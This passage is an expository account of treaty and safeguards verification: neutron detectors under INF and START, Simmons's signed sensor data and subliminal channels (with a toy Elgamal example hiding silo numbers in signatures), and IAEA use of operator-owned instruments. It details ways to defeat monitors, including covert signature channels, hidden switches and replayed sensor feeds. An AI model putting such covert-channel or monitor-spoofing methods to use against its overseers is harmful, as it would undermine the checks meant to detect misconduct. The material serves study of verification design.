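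These rules removed much of the Soviet side's reason to break a seal, because the replacement detector would have come fresh from the United States and Soviet staff could have handled it only during a brief examination in front of the inspectors. The United States, however, could have spoiled its own stored detectors in order to bring in a replacement that went through a much shorter examination. Another rule made this awkward to repeat. If a detector failed although its container showed no sign of tampering, the United States had to take it home, tell the Soviet side what had caused the fault and explain how it would prevent it in future. The Soviet side could also compare a replacement with the detector it had bought.

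### What START changed

START kept most of this system but used the detectors for a different purpose. Long-range cruise missiles could carry nuclear or conventional warheads, so inspectors used the detectors to confirm that a missile declared non-nuclear emitted no more neutrons than its surroundings. The rules are in the U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, an annex that the treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission added.

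The host no longer chose one detector in three. The monitor delivered one of each item in the set for the host to buy or examine. The host again had 30 days to give or refuse permission, and the monitor could not bring in any more until the host agreed. The monitor therefore decided which copy the host studied, and a dishonest monitor could have delivered a clean one. The host could still partly dismantle every later set to look for differences. The annex does not explain the change. One possible reason is that Sandia's detector was already familiar, since Sandia Lab News reports that the parties approved the first-generation equipment for START as well.

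START's general inspection rules, in the *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, also set out a procedure for disputes. An escort who objected to an item had to explain why, and if the team leader still disagreed, the two recorded their views in a joint document. The governments could then pursue the matter through diplomatic channels or in the commission. Meanwhile, impounded equipment stayed in storage that neither side could enter alone.

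At the base, the escort rather than an inspector now held the detector. The inspectors chose up to four points along the missile or its container, and the escort placed the detector and took two readings at each. This kept the inspectors from handling their own instrument near the weapon, but they had to watch the escort closely.

The annex defined a suspicious reading in advance. The escort first took two background readings at least ten metres from the missile, and the two sides averaged them. If the average was *B*, the threshold was *B* + 4√*B*, rounded up, so a background of 100 counts gave a threshold of 140. Neutron counts vary randomly, and the difference between two such averages typically varies by about √*B*, so a margin of 4√*B* would produce a false alarm at roughly one measurement point in 30,000. If the background was above 450 counts, the escort had to choose another place,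 because a host could otherwise have hidden a weak source in a spot with a high background. At 450 counts, a missile would have to add about 85 counts to look suspicious, compared with about 40 at a background of 100.

Inspectors also had to consider whether a container might block the neutrons. The escort could put a small neutron source inside the container, measure it from outside, and measure it again at the same distance with nothing in between. Comparing the two results would reveal shielding.

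START's test was one-sided, unlike the INF comparison with a benchmark. A detector that missed neutrons would have made a nuclear cruise missile look conventional, so a host had a simple motive to weaken it. This may be why START added a numerical test that the INF memorandum lacked. The inspectors took background readings with the small neutron source, known as a calibration source, at least three metres away. They then held it against a marked spot on the detector and took two more. Subtracting the background and dividing by the number of neutrons that the source should have delivered gave the detector's sensitivity:

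sensitivity = (average count with source − average background) ÷ (counting time × source strength)

The result had to be within 15 percent of the laboratory value recorded on the detector, and the two readings with the source could not differ by more than 30 percent. The inspectors repeated the test at the base before measuring anything.

The inspecting side supplied the neutron source. A Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission agreement describes one that emitted about 3,000 neutrons per second and that the inspecting side had calibrated beforehand. Because inspectors could bring the source on each visit, they had a reference that had not spent months in a building the host controlled, although the host examined it on arrival.

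START also had the host, rather than the inspectors, supply one type of instrument. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* includes satellite navigation receivers, which inspectors could test at the point of entry, at reference points with agreed coordinates. As with the scales at INF sites, checking against a known value made it easier to accept an instrument from the other side. The test would not expose a receiver programmed to be accurate only at those points.

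### New START and its end

New START replaced these rules in 2011. Its inspectors used the detectors mainly to check objects that the host declared non-nuclear, either beside the warheads on a missile or on a bomber. The *Annex on Inspection Activities* required the host to demonstrate to the inspectors' satisfaction that these objects were non-nuclear, but let the host decide whether to use the detector.

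Storage still required both sides to be present, with the monitor's locks and seals on the containers. The host could now supply the containers, which the monitor had done under START. This matters because a host that builds the container could build in a way around the seal.

The equipment changed little for decades. Sandia later produced a lighter and more rugged version, which DTRA inspectors first used in Russia shortly before *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) appeared. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after the single extension its terms allowed. The INF Treaty had ended in 2019 and START in 2009, so none of the three is still in force.

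### The host's chance to tamper

The examination that reassured the host also gave it the best opportunity to alter the equipment. Under both the INF and START rules, the host's technicians could open the case and handle the parts for up to five days. Inspectors were in the room, but they had to watch for tampering by people whose job was to take the detector apart. Under the INF rules, those technicians might already have spent a month alone with an identical detector, which was enough time to copy a part or practise exchanging one. A technician who found a way to exchange a part could have done so in both stored detectors, so having a spare would not have helped.

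The monitor's recheck was much shorter, with only four hours on arrival to cover the seals, the containers and the detectors. A neutron source could show that a detector had failed or lost much of its sensitivity. START's 15 percent tolerance would have let through a detector that had lost about 14 percent, though this would hardly matter with a warhead whose reading was well above the threshold. A hidden switch was a greater danger because the test would not have revealed it.

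The rules also did little to get a suspect detector into an American laboratory. Monitors had to take home a stored detector only if it had failed its test, and a competent cheat would have made sure that it passed. A failed test could also help the host. If no detector passed at a START base, the inspection continued without one, and if the host had not caused the failure, it could refuse to offer another way of settling the question. Inspectors would then have had to show that an apparent fault was sabotage, with only a few hours to examine the detector.

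The INF rules protected against a rigged detector better than START's did, because the Americans could have a canister opened at every base whatever the detector showed. Rigging it could therefore have hidden an SS-20 only in a canister that the inspectors did not choose. The detector was also a simple neutron counter, and an engineer could learn a good deal about it in a month. The same procedures would not have made a complicated computer as easy to check, either for the host looking for a transmitter or for the monitor looking for a change.

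## Signed sensor data from missile silos and seismic stations

Unlike the treaty neutron detectors, which sat idle between inspections, instruments that monitor a nuclear test ban must work all year on the other side's territory with no inspector present. Seismometers can detect an underground explosion by recording ground movement, but the host controls the land around them and can interfere with the line that carries their data. The monitoring side therefore needs proof that the readings it receives are the ones the instrument recorded. The host needs to be able to read everything the station sends, because a foreign station that sends unreadable messages could be used for spying.

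Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, spent much of his career on this problem, which he called "authentication without secrecy". *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons 1985) traces the word "host" in his papers to systems for verifying a comprehensive test ban.

### Letting the host read but not write

Suppose a sensor sends each reading as 48 bits, the size Simmons uses in his example. If it sends the reading unencrypted, the host can replace it. So the sensor adds 16 zeros to the end and encrypts all 64 bits together, with a secret key that only the sensor and the monitor have. The monitor decrypts the message and looks for the zeros. Since good encryption mixes all the bits, the host can't cut off the zeros and attach them to a different reading. If the host makes up an encrypted message, the chance that it will decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros is one in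 65,536.

This satisfies the monitor, but the host cannot read the messages. If the monitor gave the host the key, the host could also write false readings that the monitor would accept, because the same key encrypts and decrypts. The monitor could instead hand over the key after each message and use a new one for the next. The host could then read each message only after it had left its territory, and Simmons thought this might be an unacceptable risk if the message was very long.

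Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced in 1976, solved this problem by using separate keys for encryption and decryption. The sensor encrypts its data with a private key, and the host and the monitor both decrypt it with the public key. The host can therefore read each message before forwarding it but can't forge one. Digital signatures also use a private key to sign and a public key to verify, but they leave the data unencrypted.

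Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* describes the seismometer that Simmons had in mind. A tamper-proof module inside it signs every block of seismic data, and the data go to Washington, Moscow and perhaps the United Nations. The Soviet Union could read the records from an American instrument on its soil but could not counterfeit them, and Soviet instruments in the United States would work the same way.

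A monitor that kept a copy of the signing key could still forge evidence of a test that never happened, and a host that had tested could claim that the monitor had invented the record. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, answers this by linking two or more authentication channels, one from each party. Each party needs to trust only the part it contributed, and nobody can forge a record undetected unless all the parties collude. An outside arbiter can therefore accept the record too. Simmons considered this a complete technical solution after nearly two decades of work at Sandia.

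### Counting missiles without revealing where they are

Simmons had found a flaw in an earlier scheme of this kind. Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. The replies from the silos would have needed signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge.

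In *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol*, the cryptography writer Klaus Schmeh (2018) retells the story from an earlier chapter by Simmons. The United States would use trucks to move 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, sometimes carrying a dummy, so that a Soviet first strike would have to hit every silo. Each silo would contain a sealed unit with sensors to detect a missile, a transmitter, a self-destruct mechanism and a Soviet-built cryptographic module. The Soviets could query every unit, and more than 100 replies of "missile" would show that the Americans had broken the agreement.

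Some of this story is uncertain. One of Schmeh's readers objected that the SALT II arms treaty, which the story gives as the reason for the limit, did not require any cut in Minuteman missiles. Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the MX, a later American missile. Schmeh also says he could not tell from the chapter how the attack worked. Simmons's papers on signatures explain the principle much better.

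The Soviet module was the weak point because the Soviets had designed its signature method. The Americans could read every reply, but if the method allowed several valid signatures for the same reply, the module's choice among them could carry a hidden message.

Suppose a field has eight silos, numbered 0 to 7, with missiles in silos 2 and 5. The Soviets receive eight replies in shuffled order, two of them "full" and six "empty". The Americans check each reply and find only the agreed word and a valid signature. But if the module can produce eight valid signatures for each word, its choice of signature can encode its silo number in three bits. The signatures on the two "full" replies would then encode 010 and 101, which are 2 and 5 in binary, and the Soviets would know where both missiles are.

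Ten bits are enough to identify any one of 1,000 silos, because they can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Simmons's first hidden channels could carry only a couple of bits, but even two would have shown which quarter of the field a silo was in, and so how many missiles each quarter held. With all ten, an attacker could have concentrated a first strike on the 100 silos that held missiles.

Each module's reply would also have had to identify its silo. In Schmeh's account, each module held a serial number, and only the Americans knew which number belonged to which silo. A leaked serial number would not have revealed a module's location, but it would have let the Soviets track that module over time. If its reply changed from "empty" to "full" on the day a satellite image showed a truck at a particular silo, they could have matched the module to that silo.

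The National Security Agency accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the scheme, and Simmons attributed this to its cost rather than the flaw he had found.

### How a signature can carry a second message

Simmons called such a hidden path a subliminal channel. In his simplest version, the sensor has two secret keys instead of one, and the host's decryption key recovers the same message whichever one the sensor used. The sensor uses one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The monitor decrypts the message, encrypts it again with both keys, and sees which result matches the encrypted message it received. The host decrypts the same message and finds what it expected.

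Each hidden bit in this version reduces protection against forgery by one bit. With 16 check bits and three hidden ones, a forger's odds improve from one in 65,536 to one in 8,192. Simmons then found that some digital signatures could carry hidden bits without this loss of protection. One was a scheme by Taher Elgamal, in which the signer picks a new random number for each signature.

Toy numbers show how it works. All the calculations use remainders, so 30 becomes 7 when the divisor is 23.

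1. Everyone knows the prime number *p* = 23 and the base *w* = 5. The module has a secret key *u* = 3 and publishes *k* = *w*ᵘ, which is 125, or 10 after division by 23.
2. To sign a message *m*, the module picks a number *r* and calculates *x* = *w*ʳ. It then finds the *y* for which *m* = *ux* + *ry*, this time using remainders after division by 22, which is *p* − 1. The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*).
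3. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that *w*ᵐ equals *k*ˣ × *x*ʸ.

An honest module picks *r* at random. A dishonest one uses the silo number as *r*. If the message "full" has the code *m* = 10, two silos would send the following:

| Silo number, used as *r* | Signature (*x*, *y*) | The host's check | What the monitor recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | (17, 13) | 9 on both sides | 7 |
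| 9 | (11, 17) | 9 on both sides | 9 |

The monitor knows *u*, so it can recover the number by rearranging the equation in step 2 to *r* = (*m* − *ux*) ÷ *y*. Dividing by *y* here means finding the number that gives the right remainder when multiplied by *y*. The host doesn't know *u* and sees two valid signatures on the word "full".

The host could find *r* by trying every possibility if the prime were as small as 23, but not with a real prime, which has hundreds of digits. The host could still test whether *r* was one of 1,000 silo numbers, so a competent cheat would first encrypt the silo number with some random padding, making it look like any other random number. A signature in Elgamal's scheme has plenty of room for the padding because it can hide about as many bits as the message contains. By 1998, Simmons estimated that the most popular signature schemes could potentially hide a couple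 of hundred bits.

The monitor must know the signing key to read the hidden message, so it could also forge the sensor's signature. This would be a serious drawback in most uses, but it would hardly have deterred the Soviets, who were to build the module themselves.

The other scheme in Simmons's 1985 paper, by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir, was even shorter-lived, as J. M. Pollard broke it in the week after Simmons presented the work. The break did not affect the idea of a subliminal channel, but it suggests that a treaty expected to last for decades should not tie its instruments permanently to one signature scheme.

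### Taking away the choice

A subliminal channel of this kind needs at least two valid signatures for the same message, so the parties can close it by choosing a scheme that allows only one. Basic RSA, which uses no random number, is such a scheme. The host still has to check that the public key is what it appears to be, because Simmons's first secure channel relied on a number that was the product of three primes. In *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988), the signer therefore proves once, without revealing the primes, that the number in its public key is the product of exactly two primes of the right kind.

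Some signature schemes use a fixed rule to calculate *r* from the message and the secret key, so an honest signer has no choice over its value. But the host doesn't have the secret key, so it can't tell whether the module followed the rule.

If the scheme does need a random number, the host can help to produce it. In Desmedt's procedure:

1. The sensor picks a number and sends the host an encrypted copy. The encryption commits the sensor, meaning that it can't later claim to have picked a different number.
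2. The host picks a random number of its own and sends it to the sensor.
3. The sensor multiplies the two numbers, uses the product in the signature, and reveals its own number to the host.
4. The host checks the number against the encrypted copy, checks the signature, and only then lets the message leave.

The product is random if either number is random, so the host needs to trust only its own number. The sensor can't choose its number based on the host's because it committed to its own first.

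Desmedt found another method more practical. The monitor checks the message by asking the sensor questions that only the holder of the secret key can answer. The host relays the conversation and multiplies the sensor's numbers by a random factor of its own, which destroys anything hidden in them but keeps the answers correct. The host still can't forge an answer. But the proof works only once, and only for the monitor who asked the questions. One of Simmons's aims was a signed record that could be shown to an arbiter, and this method doesn't leave one.

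Desmedt acknowledged that some ways to leak information remained. A sensor can deliberately send something invalid so that the host stops the exchange, and the interruption gives the monitor one bit of information. The host notices this, so the channel is not subliminal, but the monitor still receives the bit. The signer can also hide a little information in its public key when it first publishes it. Small variations in the signal's timing or electrical form can also carry messages. To counter these, Desmedt relied on an earlier method of Simmons's in which the host also intervenes in the transmission.

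None of these remedies affects the readings themselves. A silo unit limited to reporting "full" or "empty" has no room for hidden data in its readings, but a seismometer does, because the last digits of its readings are mostly background noise. A seismometer that took 40 readings a second and hid one bit in each could leak about 3.5 million bits a day, all properly signed. The host could look for this by placing its own seismometer alongside, though two instruments never record exactly the same noise. It would be safer to agree on how coarsely the instrument rounds its readings before it signs them.

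### The test-ban network

The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. According to the National Science Foundation's *Global Neighborhood Watch* (1996), an International Monitoring System would verify compliance with it using primary and auxiliary networks of seismic stations. Some of these stations came from a global network that the foundation already supported. The treaty would also allow on-site inspections of suspicious events that the stations detect, but according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), it was not on track to enter into force.

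The system differs from the one Simmons designed for two rival powers. Host states operate stations on their own territory, and many governments use the results. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* cites the network's seismic and radionuclide data (measurements of radioactive traces) as an example of information that an international organisation shares with its members. A secret key shared by everyone would be useless here, because any state that could check a record could also forge one.

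Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key authentication for multilateral monitoring and for all critical stations in the network. This was design advice and does not describe how the stations work today. The paper also considered the effects of authenticating data at different places in the network, or not at all.

A signature protects data only from the moment of signing, so it matters where the data are signed. If the seismometer signs its own readings, nobody can alter them undetected on the way to the station's computer. If a national data centre signs them, anyone with access to the line before that point can change them first. It also matters who controls the key. When the host's technicians can use it, a valid signature shows other governments that the record came from that station and that no outsider altered it later,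 but it does not protect them against the host. The same question arises for the IAEA with instruments that plant operators own, and for AI chips that sign with a key the vendor installed.

A signature can't show that a sensor's reading was true, even if nobody can reach the signing key. Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* limits authentication to a message's source and integrity, and his complete solution of 1988 began by assuming a sound measuring system existed.

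A host can exploit that assumption without attacking the cryptography. The Americans could have shielded a missile from the sensors in its silo, and the Soviet module would have put a valid signature on a false report that the silo was empty. At a seismic station, the host could run heavy machinery nearby to drown out a small explosion. It could also cut the cable between the seismometer and the signing module and feed in a recording of a quiet day, which is a good reason to seal both in one tamper-proof case.

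The seismic network has a further defence against false data. Waves from a large explosion reach stations in many countries, so if one station falsely recorded nothing, its record would conflict with the others. Each silo was monitored only by its own unit, so no other instrument could contradict a false "empty" report. The defence is weaker for small explosions, because only the nearest stations may detect them, and those are the stations the host is most likely to operate.

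## IAEA use of instruments that plant operators own

The IAEA sometimes has to rely on a single gauge inside a nuclear plant, and that gauge may belong to the company it is inspecting. In seismic monitoring, by contrast, records from neighbouring stations may reveal that one station's record is false.

Joint-use equipment provides data to both the IAEA and the plant operator or state authority. For example, an operator could use a pressure sensor in a tank of plutonium solution to check that the process is running properly, and an inspector could use the same sensor to check the operator's accounts. Because these plants are civilian, inspectors can usually see the actual measurement, which they could not do with a warhead. The operator, as host, worries mainly about trade secrets and interruptions to production.

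The IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel to recover the plutonium, at West Valley, New York, in 1969. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that inspectors mostly watched the operator's staff take measurements and copied the numbers from the operator's instruments. At a small plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, which opened in 1971, they copied readings by hand from paper chart recorders on 25 tanks. Nobody had authenticated the recorders, but a cheat would have had to falsify several of them by hand in a consistent way. Computers make it much easier to keep falsified readings consistent.

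### Why large plants lead to shared instruments

Karlsruhe could process about 30 tonnes of fuel a year and recovered around 300 kilograms of plutonium from it. The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan has a design capacity of 800 tonnes a year, which at the same ratio would yield about eight tonnes of plutonium. A 1 percent error on that amount is 80 kilograms, ten times what the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors at such a plant need many accurate measurements throughout the year, not just a few readings at each visit.

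Inspectors also have less access to the material in these plants. *Use of Operator-provided, Installed C/S Equipment in IAEA Safeguards* (Gaertner, Yellin and Shea, 1987), written by IAEA staff, attributes this to remote and automated operation and to states' requests to reduce radiation doses. It concludes that the agency's standard equipment is unsuitable for such plants. Once a plant is running, it is hard to enter a radioactive cell to fit a second gauge next to the operator's.

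*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) lists further advantages of sharing equipment with operators. The IAEA can share the cost of buying and maintaining it, may get data that its own instruments could not provide, and may burden the operator less during inspections. Sharing costs matters more as the number of plants grows, because the IAEA's budget is not keeping pace (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019, *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards*).

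The IAEA also has a legal reason for joint use of instruments. INFCIRC/153, the model for the safeguards agreements that states conclude under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, requires the agency to "make full use" of the state's own system of accounting for nuclear material and to avoid unnecessary duplication. The agency must still verify the state's accounts, and if an instrument produced a false account, the agency cannot use that instrument to check it.

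### The IAEA's objections

Tolk and Zendel give equal space to the disadvantages. Other states may doubt that the IAEA reached its conclusions independently if its data came from the operator's equipment. The agency may also struggle to show that the data are genuine.

An operator who knows exactly how an instrument performs can plan around it. If the operator knows that a detector takes a reading every ten minutes, it can move something past the detector and back between readings.

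An operator could also exploit early access to the data. Suppose a tank holds 100 kilograms of plutonium and the IAEA's instrument, through ordinary measurement error, reads 99. An operator who sees this reading before declaring the contents could remove one kilogram and declare 99. The declaration would match both the IAEA's reading and what was left in the tank. The IAEA therefore avoids sharing data until it has the operator's declaration.

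An operator who can see when a motion sensor signals a camera to switch on can learn how much movement the sensor tolerates, which can help them cheat. Tolk and Zendel recommend disguising such signals. They also warn that operators can learn from shared data when equipment has failed, which is especially dangerous with seals.

The last objection is that making a shared instrument trustworthy can cost more than buying a separate one, even though sharing is meant to save money.

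### What the IAEA requires before it shares

The IAEA starts by assuming a very capable opponent, which *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) identifies as the plant operator with the support of its state. In Tolk and Zendel's description, this opponent knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, and can probably get a copy to practise on. It can make exact counterfeits of an enclosure it damaged while breaking in, and may know of unpublished software flaws. It can also place radiation sources or shielding near a detector to change its measurements.

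Before the IAEA authorises any equipment, either its own experts or an outside party must look for ways an opponent could defeat it. Tolk and colleagues call the first a vulnerability review and the second a vulnerability assessment. A joint-use instrument also needs an analysis of the system as the parties will use it, because an instrument that is safe when only the IAEA uses it may not be safe when the operator can see its data.

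As at a seismic station, the instrument should sign its data as close to the sensor as possible. Tolk and colleagues describe a plant where long cables carried raw signals from the sensors to the electronics that digitised them, and the builders had not enclosed the cables in tamper-indicating conduit. Correcting the mistake took several hundred metres of conduit with sealed junction boxes. Placing the electronics closer to the sensors in the original design would have avoided much of this work. Once signed, data can travel over unprotected cables. In at least one case, the IAEA's data crosses the host country's network and is stored on the host's computers.

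Everything used up to the point where data is signed needs a tamper-indicating enclosure, including the sensors, raw-data cables, stored keys and cabinets that process unsigned data. Inspectors have to examine the surfaces of these enclosures, sometimes from scaffolding and always with an escort, so smaller enclosures save time for both inspectors and operators. Electronic intrusion sensors can make some of these inspections unnecessary.

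Once the IAEA has authenticated a joint-use instrument, it seals the instrument, and the operator may not touch it without an inspector present. IAEA staff maintain the security-critical parts, and the agency has to approve software updates and will probably install them itself. If the instrument breaks down, the operator may have to wait for an inspector. The operator may also have to wait for the data, and the IAEA might never share some of it. Tolk and colleagues conclude that joint use may be the wrong choice if the delay causes the operator serious problems.

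Operators often find the IAEA's authentication requirements insulting and ask why the agency does not trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that the trust operators want would often let them alter the equipment or the data. Unless its Director General directs otherwise, the IAEA has to regard a partner as a potential adversary. This rule concerns evidence rather than the operator's character. It can help an honest operator, because unauthenticated data could put a plant under suspicion through an error or someone else's interference.

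### Splitting the signal

Few operators could run a plant if they had to make their declarations before seeing the readings. One solution is to split (or "branch") the signal, so that the operator's sensor still feeds the control room while a second path carries a copy to the inspectors.

Branching the signal solves the problem of delay, but the IAEA can't hold back its data because the operator immediately sees everything the inspectors receive. The signal should be split, and the data signed, close to the sensor, though the operator could still tamper with the sensor itself.

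The IAEA therefore has to check operators' measurements in other ways. According to the IAEA glossary, its inspectors watch the operator's staff measure and calibrate, have them measure standards that the agency supplies (objects whose contents it already knows), and take samples to a laboratory. The IAEA uses the results to make its own estimate of how accurate the operator's system is.

### The Los Alamos method

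*Authentication of Nuclear Material Assays Made with In-Plant Instruments* (Hatcher, Hsue and Russo, 1982) presents a general procedure, developed at Los Alamos, for authenticating assays, which are measurements of how much nuclear material an item contains. The procedure was meant to let inspectors use assays from an instrument that the operator owned, maintained and ran.

The inspector needs to know that the item is the one the operator declared, that the assay is correct, and that nobody changed the result afterwards. Hatcher and colleagues found that others had dealt with identifying the item and protecting the result, but that the literature had almost nothing on confirming that the assay is correct.

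An odd reading is more likely to come from an ordinary fault, such as a broken instrument or a careless technician, than from tampering. The operator's own quality checks can remove most of these faults, which leaves deliberate interference. Someone could disable the instrument at a crucial moment, shift its calibration by a fixed amount, or make it so erratic that real losses disappear in the noise. The hardest interference to detect is a hidden switch, which Hatcher and colleagues call a "button under the table" and which also worries monitors of warhead equipment.

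Hatcher and colleagues' first method, external authentication, compares some of the operator's results with measurements that the IAEA controls from start to finish. The inspector obtains a protected copy of all the operator's readings, chooses some of the items at random, guards them, and has them measured again. Hatcher and colleagues compare this to customs checks, in which officers ask every traveller to declare goods and then search a random few.

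Suppose an operator removes 50 grams of plutonium from each of 100 cans that held 1,000 grams, taking five kilograms in total. The operator also makes the plant's instrument read about 5 percent too high, so it still shows 1,000 grams for each can. The inspector picks ten cans and sends samples to the IAEA's laboratory. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), laboratory analysis is typically accurate to better than 1 percent, or about 10 grams here. The laboratory would find about 950 grams in each can, so a single can would probably reveal the fraud.

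Portable detectors are faster but accurate only to a few percent. At 3 percent, the uncertainty for one can would be nearly 30 grams, so a gap of 50 grams would be suspicious but not conclusive. Averaging ten cans would reduce the uncertainty to about 9 grams if the errors were random. If the detector read 3 percent high on every can, averaging would not help.

The operator might instead remove 500 grams from each of ten cans and use a hidden switch to make only those cans read as full. The total loss is the same, and measuring any one of these cans would expose it. The chance that the inspector picks at least one of them is about 67 percent with a sample of ten cans and about 90 percent with a sample of 20. If the operator learned which cans the inspector would pick before the readings were final, it could leave those cans alone.

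External authentication works even if the inspector doesn't understand the instrument, so a more sophisticated switch doesn't help the operator. It requires either samples that the IAEA can ship or a suitable portable detector. Without either, inspectors have to test the instrument itself, which Hatcher and colleagues call internal authentication.

They assess nine techniques for this. In one, the instrument measures standards that the IAEA has kept under its own protection. In another, called "add-a-gram", the instrument measures an unknown sample, then measures it again with a standard added. If the instrument reports correctly, the reading should rise by exactly the amount in the standard. The table shows an example with a sample that really contains 100 grams and a standard of 50 grams.

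| Measurement | Honest instrument | Reads 10% high | Reads 10 g high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample alone | 100 g | 110 g | 110 g |
| Sample and standard together | 150 g | 165 g | 160 g |
| Increase | 50 g | 55 g | 50 g |
| Standard alone | 50 g | 55 g | 60 g |

The 10 percent error shows up as an increase of 55 grams instead of 50. The fixed error of 10 grams cancels out, so the add-a-gram test does not detect it. Measuring the standard alone would reveal the fixed error, unless a hidden switch turned it off whenever the plant's material was absent. With such a switch, the instrument would pass both tests and still overstate the plutonium in every sample by 10 grams.

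Hatcher and colleagues also consider hiding from the instrument's operator whether an item is a standard or a sample. They like the idea but doubt that an inspector could rule out every covert way of telling them apart. Comparing several instruments, or several readings from one instrument, can reveal inconsistencies, but it is hard to quantify how much assurance this gives.

The most widely useful techniques keep the inspector close to the hardware. Inspectors can check a simple, visible part by eye. Seals suit a part that is hard to reach and rarely needs maintenance. For a complex part that needs frequent access, it may be best to swap in an identical one that the IAEA has kept in its custody. Hatcher and colleagues thought that replacing software was generally easier than inspecting it, but replacement only works if the agency has a copy it trusts.

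### Rokkasho

The IAEA began preparing for Rokkasho in 1987, well before it had a plan for inspecting a plant of that size. From 1988 to 1992, more than 50 experts from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA advised on how to inspect such a plant. They preferred independent instruments but accepted that limited space and money would sometimes force the IAEA to use the operator's.

The result was more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. Ehinger and Johnson list 18 types of system, not counting one software package. The IAEA shared 17 of them with Japanese state inspectors, and the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), also took data from five of those 17.

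The IAEA put more effort into monitoring the more important tanks. An operator can measure the depth of liquid in a tank by blowing air through a tube into the liquid, because pushing bubbles out takes more pressure when the liquid is deeper. For the 12 most important tanks and other vessels, the inspectors installed their own pressure instruments, which measured volume to within 0.05 percent. For 80 less important vessels, they split the signals from the operator's industrial sensors and sent the copies to their own cabinets in each building.

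Each of those 80 signals would be weak evidence alone, so software compares them. If 500 litres leave one tank, about 500 litres should arrive in the next. The software also compares each tank's behaviour over time with reference patterns and raises an alarm if they differ. To hide a loss, an operator would have to falsify the readings from a series of tanks consistently and make them agree with the inspectors' own measurements of the 12 vessels.

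Independent instruments could still share a fault with the operator's equipment. The instruments on the 12 vessels were connected to tubes that the operator had built into the vessels. In the tank where the plant first measures dissolved fuel accurately, the builders had fitted sheaths around the tubes to hold them steady. Air collected under the sheaths and caused false pressure readings, although the Japanese had built an exact copy of the tank beforehand to study it. The fault appeared during commissioning, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost. It was a design error rather than fraud, but no signature or seal on the pressure instruments would have revealed it.

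Inspectors also share the operator's machinery for taking samples. Small jugs travel through a network of pipes at 20 metres per second to one of 23 sampling benches, where a needle fills them from the chosen tank. They then travel on to a laboratory. The inspectors load their own empty jugs, and their own sensors along the pipes record when each jug passes, so a stop along the way would show up as a delay. The IAEA and the Japanese state also share the laboratory, where each must be able to reach its own conclusions.

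In one case, the IAEA planned to share the operator's system for measuring plutonium in waste drums, but gave up because it could not justify the cost of authenticating the system. Inspectors instead measured a random selection of drums with a standard IAEA gamma-ray detector, which was in effect external authentication.

Most of the systems at Rokkasho had few or no authentication features when they were installed, and adding them later increased the cost significantly. Ehinger and Johnson now recommend independent systems for the operator, the state and the IAEA wherever possible. They think it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own the equipment from the start, but they give no cost figures. They accept that physical constraints in a plant will always force the parties to share some instruments.

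### Euratom's practice

Inspectors from the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) work in many of the same plants as the IAEA's, and the two teams coordinated their work at Karlsruhe. By 1990, Euratom had spent five years testing, buying and calibrating modern instruments and putting them into routine use. *Authentication of Installed Instrumentation and Validation of Operators Equipment for Safeguards Use* (Smith, Chare and colleagues, 1990) distinguishes the authentication of these installed instruments from the "validation" of operator-owned equipment, including its software.

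Euratom later used software called RADAR to collect data automatically from instruments across a plant's network. It also worked with Sandia on the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), a device to feed RADAR with data from operators' instruments. According to a European Commission summary, *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, the inspector has to be confident of receiving a true and complete copy of the operator's data, and the operator has to know that the copying will not put the plant at unacceptable risk.

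Earlier attempts at branching used simple splitters on the signal line. EDAS instead copies the data passing between the operator's instrument and computer, adds the time, signs and encrypts the copy, and sends it to the inspectors. According to *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation* (Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014), it copies the bits "blindly", without interpreting them. This keeps the device simpler and leaves less software in which someone could hide an error. To interpret the bits, the inspectors need to know how the operator's instrument encodes its readings.

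Sandia had developed the device, so its partners did not rely only on Sandia's tests. *Testing The Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* (Thomas, 2014) describes a plan in which Sandia, the Commission's energy department and its research centre at Ispra would each carry out different tests. A field trial followed at the Springfields nuclear fuel plant in England, where the prototypes were to copy data from a barcode scanner and a weighing scale. Finch and colleagues describe the trial but do not mention any routine use.

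The trial's modest targets suited joint use because barcodes and weights are not very sensitive. Finch and colleagues propose something similar for a planned Swedish plant that would seal spent fuel into canisters for burial. The plant's cranes would already weigh and track each load, so inspectors could use those records to follow the fuel. The records would have to be reliable because nobody could check the fuel again after burial.

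### Commercial components

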